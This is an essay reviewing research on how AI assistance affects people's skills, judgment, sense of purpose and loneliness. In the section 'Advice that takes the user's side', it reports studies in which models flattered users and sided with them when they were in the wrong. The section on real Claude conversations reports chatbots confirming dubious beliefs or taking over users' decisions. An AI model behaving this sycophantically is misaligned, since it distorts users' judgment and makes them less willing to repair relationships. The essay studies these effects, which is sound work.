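Liu and colleagues saw the problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. This time everyone first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. They removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, then removed it before the final test so that both groups lost an on-screen aid.

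The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the control group 77%. The difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), but it amounts to less than a fifth of a problem per person. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The better of the two fraction experiments is therefore evidence of a small loss in performance, but only weak evidence that AI makes people give up.

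In the third experiment, 201 participants answered five reading comprehension questions from SAT practice material with or without AI, then three more without it. The AI group got 76% of the last three right, and the control group got 89%. The AI group also skipped 8% of them, compared with 1% for the control group, and here the difference was significant. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passage by then. This is better evidence about giving up than the second experiment, but it comes from far fewer people.

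In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so this doesn't establish that asking for hints is safe, and Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison is not necessarily causal.

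The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI, solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Since they worked much as the control group did, most of that gap presumably comes from differences between the people in the two groups. People who choose to ask for answers may also differ from others in ways that three easy problems at the start wouldn't reveal. For example, someone who wants to finish quickly is likely to both ask for answers and rush the final problems.

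*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help available on request, then alone again. Those who requested help did worse at the end, but people who need help are often worse at puzzles anyway, so this result doesn't show that the help caused the difference. People also asked for help more often when it was easier to get, which is a reason to expect them to rely more on chatbots that answer instantly.

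Liu and colleagues propose two explanations for their results. People who see AI finish a problem in seconds may come to feel that doing it themselves takes too long. They may also fail to find out what they can do alone, and so lose confidence. A simpler explanation is that the control group was warmed up from solving a dozen similar problems. Liu and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. They also describe the results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, which seems premature after a 15-minute session.

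### People who kept or gained skill

Some studies found the opposite. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-service workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour, and the newest and least skilled workers improved the most.

The assistant occasionally went down. During these outages, workers who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. The gain was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely, which is roughly the reverse of what Liu and colleagues would predict. The workers seem to have learned from the suggestions.

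The study measured people's work at their actual jobs over months, which is more realistic than having them solve fraction problems on a research platform. But outages are rare and short, and the researchers did not choose when they happened. Handling a chat quickly is also a narrower skill than understanding the product. Other workplace studies found less learning. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which AI worked like an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training, whose new abilities did not last after they lost access to it.

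The board game Go offers evidence over a longer period. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made since 1950. The quality of human moves had barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before.

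Professionals can't consult AI during tournament games, so these ratings measure unassisted performance. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that programs recommend, and a program is likely to rate moves highly if they resemble its own. Even so, it would be strange to call this deskilling, because people got better at the game during years with machines that played far better than they did.

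AI tutors have also done well in some trials. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Greg Kestin and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student had one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in class, with a test after each. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor as in class, in less time. The researchers had designed the tutor to guide students one step at a time without giving them whole solutions.

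In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues at the World Bank ran six weeks of after-school sessions in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025) reports that these pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme. But the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional hours with a teacher. These trials show that people can learn from AI systems, but neither compared the AI tutor with an equal amount of good small-group teaching by a person.

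### What makes the difference

The good and bad results differ most clearly in who does the thinking. The Harvard students had to work through each step, and Go players have to find their own moves when they compete. In the Turkish trial, pupils could copy the ordinary chatbot's answers but had to use the tutor's hints. That trial is especially useful because the researchers decided which pupils got which system, whereas people in the studies by Shen and Tamkin and by Liu and colleagues chose for themselves.

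How much people learn from an AI's answer also depends on whether they can use it for the next problem. The customer-service workers could follow the AI's suggestions closely and still learn, which suggests that people don't always have to struggle first. A good reply to one customer who can't log in will work for the next, but knowing that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 doesn't help with another fraction problem unless you also understand how to get there. Copying may teach people a good deal in jobs where the same situations keep coming up, but very little in jobs where each case is new.

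People also learn more when they expect to work without the AI. Professional Go players must play well without it to keep winning, whereas Shen and Tamkin's programmers had no further use for Trio. In Kosmyna and colleagues' essay experiment, most ChatGPT users could quote their own essays once they knew they would be asked to. But a reason to learn is probably not enough, since the Turkish pupils presumably cared about their mathematics and still did worse after using the ordinary chatbot.

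Existing skill may offer some protection. Go professionals had mastered the game before they studied with AI, much as the pupils who benefited from calculators already knew their multiplication facts. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, those whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users who appeared on the rosters of the elite International Olympiad in Informatics or International Collegiate Programming Contest. These are correlations, and elite programmers may have used AI differently or had coaches who made them practise without it.

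If this is right, AI may harm beginners most and people who are already skilled least. That would be easy to miss in a workplace where the senior staff learned their jobs before AI and see no decline in themselves. But the evidence is mixed. The newest customer-service workers gained the most from AI, and in Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers at every level of experience scored lower on average if they had used it.

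### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments were very short. Participants in the studies by Liu and colleagues used AI for less than 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin's programmers for up to 35. The Turkish pupils had four sessions, and the Polish doctors had about three months. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect would have lasted for hours or days. People who solve fewer fraction problems just after losing a chatbot may recover within hours.

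The effects could also grow. A programmer who learns one library badly can look it up later, but after five years of learning every library badly, they may not know what to look up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. It points out that experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learned.

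The longer studies don't fill the gap. The accounting firm relied on its software for years, but the case has no comparison group. The Go data also cover years, but they come from elite players who were trying to improve. Among the trials that randomly assigned learners to study with or without AI, Barcaui's had the longest delay between studying and testing, at 45 days. The students who had used ChatGPT still did worse on that surprise test.

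## What happens to judgment when the machine answers first?

The fraction problems and Python exercises in the studies of skill had answers that could be marked right or wrong, but many decisions don't. Judgment here means deciding what matters, what to believe and when to doubt. A manager uses it when she decides whether an employee's excuse is true, and whether it would be fair to fire him even if it isn't.

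Suppose the manager asks a chatbot, follows its advice, and fires someone she should have kept. That decision was wrong, but her own judgment may be as good as ever. If she asks the chatbot about every difficult employee for five years, she may become less able to decide such cases alone, even if its advice is excellent every time. Nearly all the research on AI and judgment measures immediate wrong decisions like the firing.

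### Automation bias and "cognitive surrender"

Automation bias means accepting a system's output without enough scrutiny, even when there is evidence that it is wrong. For example, a pharmacist might use software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. At first she checks each prescription herself before looking at the software's result. The two nearly always agree, so after a while she looks at the result first. When the software finds nothing, she reads the prescription expecting it to be fine, and eventually she only glances at it. One day the software misses a dangerous combination, and she hands over both drugs even though their names are in front of her.

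Psychologists call this an error of omission, because the pharmacist failed to act when the system didn't warn her. In an error of commission, a person does something because the system wrongly recommends it, such as refusing to fill a safe prescription. Each step towards the pharmacist's mistake was fairly sensible. If the software misses one dangerous combination in 1,000 prescriptions and a proper check takes a minute, she spends more than 16 hours on checks for each mistake she catches. That may well be worth it when a mistake could kill someone, but people understandably stop checking.

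*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how readily people adopt an AI system's wrong answers. The experiments used seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

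In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT on each one. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

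The third experiment, with 450 people, added a test of whether motivation helps. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This is the share of puzzles that people solved:

| | No AI | AI set to give the right answer | AI set to give the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
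| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The two columns with AI include puzzles where people had the chatbot but never opened it, so they probably understate its effect on people who did open it.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the AI and got a wrong answer adopted it 73% of the time.

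That figure exaggerates the AI's influence. The AI's wrong answers were ones people tend to think of anyway, and the group without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thinks about the bat and ball for a minute, settles on ten cents, and then sees ChatGPT give the same answer would count as having surrendered. Comparing the groups is a better guide, because who had AI and when it was wrong were both random. By that measure, the AI's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment.

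Following the AI also wasn't a bad policy, since people who had the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people without it, even though it was wrong about half the time. By the same arithmetic, they would have broken even if it had been right only about 36% of the time. Participants also had no reason to suspect that it had been tampered with. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The worrying part is that people with AI were 12 points more confident in their answers but only about five points more accurate.

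Pay and feedback made people more selective. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% without pay and feedback, and followed slightly more of the right ones. But people with pay and feedback also did much better without AI. Wrong answers lowered their scores by about 19 points from that higher baseline, which is no less than the 12-point drop for people without pay or feedback. Shaw and Nave combined pay and feedback, so it is unclear which had more effect.

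Time pressure had a different effect in the second experiment, where some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. Those who used it at most once solved 34%. A hurried person can therefore gain or lose a lot by using a chatbot, depending on how reliable it is.

Each experiment lasted a single session and measured wrong decisions made during it. Shaw and Nave did not test whether people reasoned worse afterwards, but the second and third experiments included one puzzle without AI, at a random point among the others. Without time pressure or pay, people solved it 47% and 42% of the time, close to the 46% in the first experiment for people who never had AI. These results show no sign of the immediate loss that Liu and colleagues reported with fractions. The comparison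 is crude because the researchers recruited the groups differently and some people reached the puzzle before they had used the chatbot much.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' claim that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven trick puzzles are a narrow basis for that claim, because they have short, definite answers and participants had little to lose by getting them wrong.

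### Surveys of critical thinking

Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025). They collected 936 examples of how these workers had used AI in their jobs and asked how much critical thinking they had done. Workers with more confidence in AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills tended to think more critically, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025).

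Lee and colleagues also found that AI shifted workers' thinking toward verifying information, fitting the AI's output into their work, and supervising the task as a whole. According to Microsoft Research, people may review output more thoroughly when they think more is at stake. If that is accurate, some of the reduced effort is sensible, since few people need to think hard about the wording of an email that reschedules a meeting.

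The survey by Lee and colleagues measures how much effort people think they made on particular tasks, not whether they made wrong decisions or lost ability. A worker who reads an AI's draft instead of writing her own will probably report less effort, but she may still be able to write one as well as ever. She also has to guess how hard she would have thought without AI, and those who check least may have the least accurate picture of what they missed. Even accurate answers could not show whether anyone's thinking had got worse, because the researchers surveyed people only once and had no baseline.

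Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, came closer to measuring ability. PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025) describes a survey of 666 people that covered their AI use and measured their critical thinking, partly through self-reports and partly through performance. Respondents who used AI more frequently scored lower on critical thinking. Gerlich also interviewed 50 people. The journal published a correction to the paper later that year.

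A correlation like this could arise without AI harming anyone. People who dislike hard thinking may both score lower and use AI more. Shaw and Nave's first experiment supports this explanation, because participants who got less enjoyment from effortful thinking consulted the chatbot more often, and the session was too short for the chatbot to have changed their tastes. Younger people could also use AI more and score lower for unrelated reasons. Interviews can't separate these explanations, since a person who believes AI has made her lazier doesn't know how she would have turned out without it.

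Gerlich's study compares different people at one point in time, so it is at most weak evidence that their abilities declined. To show decline, Gerlich would have needed to test the same people more than once and compare them with similar people who used AI less.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask AI systems about their quarrels, where the answer is harder to check. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter users too much. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

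The researchers tested how this affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the Reddit community that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned to a version that was sycophantic or one that was not.

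People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, or 25%. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 21% to 28% lower. It made no significant difference whether the reply was warm or neutral, or whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. People who thought the adviser was more objective were more affected.

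Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, and a Reddit vote is a poor way to decide. But people were randomly assigned to the two chatbots, so the two groups should have been at fault about equally often. Any difference in how right they felt came from the chatbot, not the facts of the quarrel. This is good evidence that sycophantic advice distorts judgment today, at least for a few minutes.

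It is less clear how much of the difference is harm, because Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with franker advice and had no control group that didn't discuss its conflict with anyone. Part of the difference may come from the franker chatbot making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. If so, the experiment is also evidence that AI can improve moral judgment. The researchers measured what people were willing to do and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

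In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) analyzed the chats and found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. That suggests how a temporary distortion could become a lasting one. Someone who takes every quarrel to such a chatbot gets little practice at imagining how the other person sees her. She may well go back to it, since participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. But no participant used the chatbot long enough to show whether the distortion would last.

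### Real conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. These are their descriptions of the two upper levels, in shortened form:

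| What the AI could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | It supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks it to decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment |
| Actions | The user often asks what to do and delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life |

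Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

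The AI's ratings are approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so this still allows a good deal of disagreement, such as the AI calling a conversation moderate when a person would call it mild.

Signs of actual harm were even rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, people seemed to have adopted a false belief and in some cases acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they seemed to have done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a partner an AI-written message and then regretting that it didn't sound like them. The researchers detected no distorted value judgments that week. But they could see harm only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, and people who have taken on someone else's values may never notice, so the true rates are probably higher.

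In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their values, presumably because many of these users expressed regret, but above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

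The high ratings may be for good advice. A conversation can count as moderate because the user keeps asking what to do, even if the answers are good. Sharma and colleagues compare the situation to visiting a doctor, who has a lot of power over a patient's choices but usually doesn't abuse it. Still, a company can't tell from thumbs up and down whether its users are handing over too many decisions.

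Cheng and colleagues worry that companies will make the problem worse by training models on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this on 360 artificial prompts that invited the AI to take over a decision or confirm a dubious belief. They selected answers with a preference model, a program companies use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Selecting more strongly for preferred answers barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. So the incentive may be weaker than the raw ratings suggest, though this preference model didn't reliably discourage such answers either.

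Disempowerment potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users rated. The increase appeared even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal questions can't fully explain it. But different kinds of users may be leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems.

The study concerns decisions today, and Sharma and colleagues say that they measure outcomes rather than capacities. They could not follow the same person from one conversation to the next. Some users said things that sound like weakened judgment, including that they could no longer think for themselves. But people in a crisis often struggle to decide anything, and they may be especially likely to turn to a chatbot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

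### Do people need to make their own choices to learn judgment?

Philosophers have an argument that AI could cause long-term harm even if its advice is good. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. He also observed that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation, because this ability develops through experience.

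Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, applied this idea to machines in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that moral skills need repeated practice in the right circumstances, and that technology can take that practice away. One of her examples is robots that look after people. A man who cares for his ageing father has to learn to be patient and to notice what his father needs but won't ask for, and he may not learn these things if a robot does the caring. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman make a similar argument about small, practical everyday decisions in *AI and Phronesis* (2022). They think people develop judgment by making these decisions, so handing them to AI systems could slowly make people less competent at the important ones.

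Suppose a woman has to decide whether to tell a friend that his business plan is hopeless. She weighs the risk of hurting him against the risk that he loses his savings, chooses her words, and sees how he reacts. If he is hurt, she can ask herself what she overlooked. If a chatbot makes the decision and writes the message, she still sees his reaction, but she learns less from it because she never weighed the risks herself.

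The argument is plausible, but it assumes that practice on small decisions carries over to large ones. If it carries over as little as working memory training usually does, letting an AI choose a restaurant will have little effect on a person's ability to decide whether to leave her husband. The argument is stronger when people hand over decisions that resemble the important ones, such as how to answer an angry sister or whether to forgive a colleague. Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential in conversations about similar matters.

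One reply is that good advice has always improved judgment. People learn how to behave from parents, friends, teachers and novels, and few think they would be wiser if they had worked everything out alone. Vallor also accepts that technology can build moral skills. A chatbot that asks the woman what she is afraid of, or describes how her friend might see the situation, may well make her better at such decisions. Sharma and colleagues give a conversation their lowest rating for value distortion when the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.

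This reply works for advice that leaves some of the judgment to people and sometimes tells them they are wrong. It works less well for the answers Cheng and colleagues studied, because people rarely improve by hearing that they were right. A friend who hears about the same quarrel for the fifth time may lose patience and point out that the other person has a case, but the models were much readier than people to take the user's side.

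People might also learn when to defer, which is part of good judgment. Most of us can't judge a surgeon's technique, but we can find out how her patients fared and trust her on that basis. Shaw and Nave's third experiment offers some support, since people who received pay and feedback rejected about twice as many wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones. They still accepted most of the wrong answers, but they had only seven puzzles to learn from.

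However, those people found out within seconds whether each answer was right. Personal and moral decisions seldom provide such feedback. A man who leaves his partner on a chatbot's advice will never see how things would have gone if he had stayed, and if the chatbot then assures him he did the right thing, he has even less reason to doubt the advice. People can probably learn when to trust AI about puzzles, directions or spelling, but it is much less clear how they would learn when to trust it about personal and moral decisions.

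None of these studies tested the philosophers' claim directly. To do that, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had long relied on it for personal decisions, then see how well they decided without it. The researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a good decision.

If the philosophers are right, the risk is probably greatest for the young. A 50-year-old who starts asking a chatbot about her quarrels can compare its advice with decades of her own choices. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had had "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person. Some of them may have had nobody better to ask, and a patient chatbot could teach them something. But if they mostly ask it to decide for them, they could reach adulthood having made few difficult decisions themselves, and so never develop the skill of judgment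 ("never-skilling").

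## Can AI weaken people's sense of purpose and their ties to others?

A person can keep all their skills and still lose much of their reason to use them. For example, a translator may read four languages as well as ever, but her clients may only want her to glance over a machine translation. A withdrawal test would show no loss of skill. But she may still have lost something, because translating was valuable to her in itself and she now does very little of it.

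### What makes a life meaningful?

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that people's lives are meaningful when they are actively engaged with things that are worth engaging with. On her view, a man who happily spends every evening counting his bathroom tiles doesn't gain meaning from it, because the activity isn't worthwhile. A surgeon's work is worthwhile, but she is not engaged with it if she saves lives and feels nothing about it. AI could affect either people's engagement or the worth of what they do. For example, a translator might stop caring about her work, or her share of it might shrink until there is little in it to care about.

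Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement must be difficult and that the person must bring it about competently, not by luck. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, illustrates the idea with Mount Everest. Someone who reaches the summit by helicopter misses most of the value of being there, which comes from the climb. If this is right, an AI system that supplies a result faster can remove part of what made the result worth having.

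Not everyone accepts this. Someone who thinks that a good life is simply one that feels good would have no objection to the helicopter.

### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm apply these ideas to work. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Achieving things is a large part of what makes work meaningful.
2. How much someone has achieved depends on how valuable the result is, how far their own actions brought it about, what it cost them in effort and training, and, to a lesser extent, whether they did it freely.
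3. When machines take over part of a job, the people who remain tend to have less valuable tasks, contribute less to the result, and put less into it.
4. Their remaining tasks seldom make up for this.
5. So automation tends to make work less meaningful, even for people who keep their jobs.

They call the shortfall an achievement gap. Suppose a council officer has to find out why homeless families in her city wait so long for a flat. A few years ago she would have spent three months reading case files and talking to caseworkers, until she noticed that one form kept going to the wrong office. Now an AI system reads the files overnight, spots the misdirected form and drafts a forty-page report. She corrects some figures, rewrites the summary and signs it. The council fixes the problem about three months sooner than it would have without the AI, and families spend less time waiting for flats.

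The report is as valuable as ever, but her part, the corrections and the summary, is worth much less than the discovery. Almost any colleague could have made those corrections, and the work took her two afternoons instead of three months. She did it as freely as before, and Danaher and Nyholm agree that automation has little effect on that. If a friend congratulates her, she may feel that she doesn't deserve it. If the report is wrong, she will probably get the blame anyway, because she signed it.

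The fourth premise looks the weakest. The officer now has almost three months free, which she could spend persuading the council to build more flats, or talking to families about problems that never reach the case files. She would then achieve more over the year, even though she achieved less in writing the report. AI can clearly remove achievement from particular tasks, but that doesn't show that people will achieve less in their working lives as a whole. Danaher and Nyholm also accept that pointless difficulty adds nothing to an achievement, so the officer wouldn't have achieved more by copying out the files by hand. A reply to them, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, shares their general concern about automation but finds this claim much less worrying because it rests on ambiguous concepts.

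Still, the officer doesn't decide how to use the time she saves. Her employer might give her ten more AI reports to check. Danaher and Nyholm expect creative and supervisory work to go mostly to a small elite, and they cite warehouse workers who follow routes planned by an algorithm as an example of workers outside that elite. Their argument can't establish how often workers get something better to do, which is an empirical question.

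### Going back to work without AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether using AI affects how people feel about the work they do without it. In four experiments, more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as drafting emails and writing performance reviews. Fortune (2025) reports that some participants used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second without it, while others did both unaided.

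The researchers summarise the results in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. ChatGPT improved participants' work, and the reviews they wrote with it were longer and more analytical. But when these participants moved on to a task without it, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. People who worked without ChatGPT throughout felt much the same as before.

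These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. On a seven-point scale, a fall in motivation from 5 to 4.45 would be an 11% change and a rise in boredom from 2.5 to 3 would be a 20% change, though both are about half a point.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people lose interest because AI takes over the most stimulating parts of a task and makes them feel less in control. Lost control can't be the whole explanation, because they also found that people felt more in control again when they returned to working alone, which is when their motivation fell. The unaided task may have seemed dull compared with working with AI. Because the study looked at two tasks in a row, it can't show whether the boredom would last until the next morning.

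Even a short effect could matter, because people at work switch between tasks with and without AI all day. If each task done without AI feels slightly duller than it used to, people have a reason to hand the next one to AI. Nobody has shown this, but it is a plausible way for a brief feeling to cause a lasting change in how people work.

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a similar experiment by Yidan Yin and colleagues (2026), who asked professionals to do writing tasks typical of their jobs. One group wrote unaided, one worked with AI, and one copied and pasted the AI's answers. Everyone then did a second task unaided. According to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*, 269 people took part, and those who worked with AI wrote their own drafts before asking it for improvements.

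After the first task, people who had copied the AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of it than people who wrote their own. They also rated their work as nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who wrote a draft before using AI showed no meaningful difference from those who wrote unaided. Among those who had copied, meaning and confidence were still lower after the second task. Penn State takes this as a sign that the losses are not easily undone, though the whole experiment took only 20 to 30 minutes.

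It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from AI. People told to copy and paste text will probably find the task rather meaningless wherever the text comes from. A group that copied a colleague's text would have helped to separate the effect of AI from the effect of copying.

Other research suggests that people's role matters more than whether they use AI at all. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when AI leaves people a passive role early in a creative task, they can be less satisfied and produce worse work, and that better writers may suffer more. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work more meaningful when they worked directly with AI, took part in decisions, and remained accountable for the results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater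 employee engagement, partly through more meaningful work, though people already engaged in their jobs may also be keener to work with AI.

The results are not entirely consistent. *Beyond Performance*, a conference poster by Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), reports that AI use lowered both meaning and ownership among 408 participants. The effect was weaker among people who liked their jobs.

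### Whose idea was it?

In her paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence Reliance and Executive Function Attenuation*, Sarah Baldeo (2026) studied how much 1,923 working adults felt that work done with AI was their own. AfroTech reports that she recruited them through professional networks, online forums, LinkedIn and direct invitations. They could use any chatbot, however they liked, for tasks such as choosing between competing projects or revising a plan.

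People who changed or rejected more of the AI's suggestions reported more confidence in their own reasoning and a stronger sense of authorship than those who accepted the suggestions with few changes. According to a press release from ID Quotient (2026), a company that Baldeo runs, 58% of participants agreed that "AI did most of the thinking". In the release, she attributes the greater confidence of the more active users to their use of the tool.

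The study can't support that causal claim, because participants chose how much of the AI's output to change. A financial analyst who knows budgets well will correct more of an AI's budget advice than a beginner would. She will also be more confident in her own reasoning, as she already was before using the chatbot. The people who answered an invitation on LinkedIn may also be unusually interested in AI. The findings are about confidence, and ID Quotient accepts that they do not support claims of cognitive decline, although the word "attenuation" in the paper's title suggests weakened mental abilities.

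Self-reports are better evidence on some questions than on others. The analyst is the best judge of whether she was bored or whether a plan feels like hers. She is a much worse judge of whether her reasoning has declined, since someone whose reasoning is poor may not notice. Her feelings also can't establish whether she achieved anything in Bradford's sense, because that depends on what she did, and she could be proud of a plan she barely worked on.

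*The convergence paradox* describes a "ghostwriter effect", in which people who produce text with AI feel less ownership of it even when they formally claim to be its author. That feeling returns only as they contribute more to the work themselves. Similarly, students interviewed for *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration* said they kept a sense of ownership when they set the goals, revised the text in their own voice, and could explain the result.

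### Loneliness and companion chatbots

People also find purpose in being close to others, and some now turn to chatbots for company. Services such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, and people use general assistants in the same way.

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to one. The relief was about as large as after talking to another person, and larger than after watching YouTube videos. In another of their experiments, people continued to get relief over a week of daily conversations. But people could feel better after a conversation and still have fewer friends a year later.

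In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

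On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between the kinds of chatbot. After adjusting for time spent talking, people using either voice were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. That is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which few people would notice. But the voices led people to talk for longer, around six minutes a day compared with just over four for text. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of randomising, which makes this comparison less trustworthy.

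People assigned to discuss personal topics became slightly less emotionally dependent than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. The advantages of the voices also faded among people who talked for longer.

The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But the researchers didn't decide how long each person talked. A woman whose partner leaves her in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier, and adjusting for her starting scores wouldn't account for the breakup. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they missed any that developed in the first few days.

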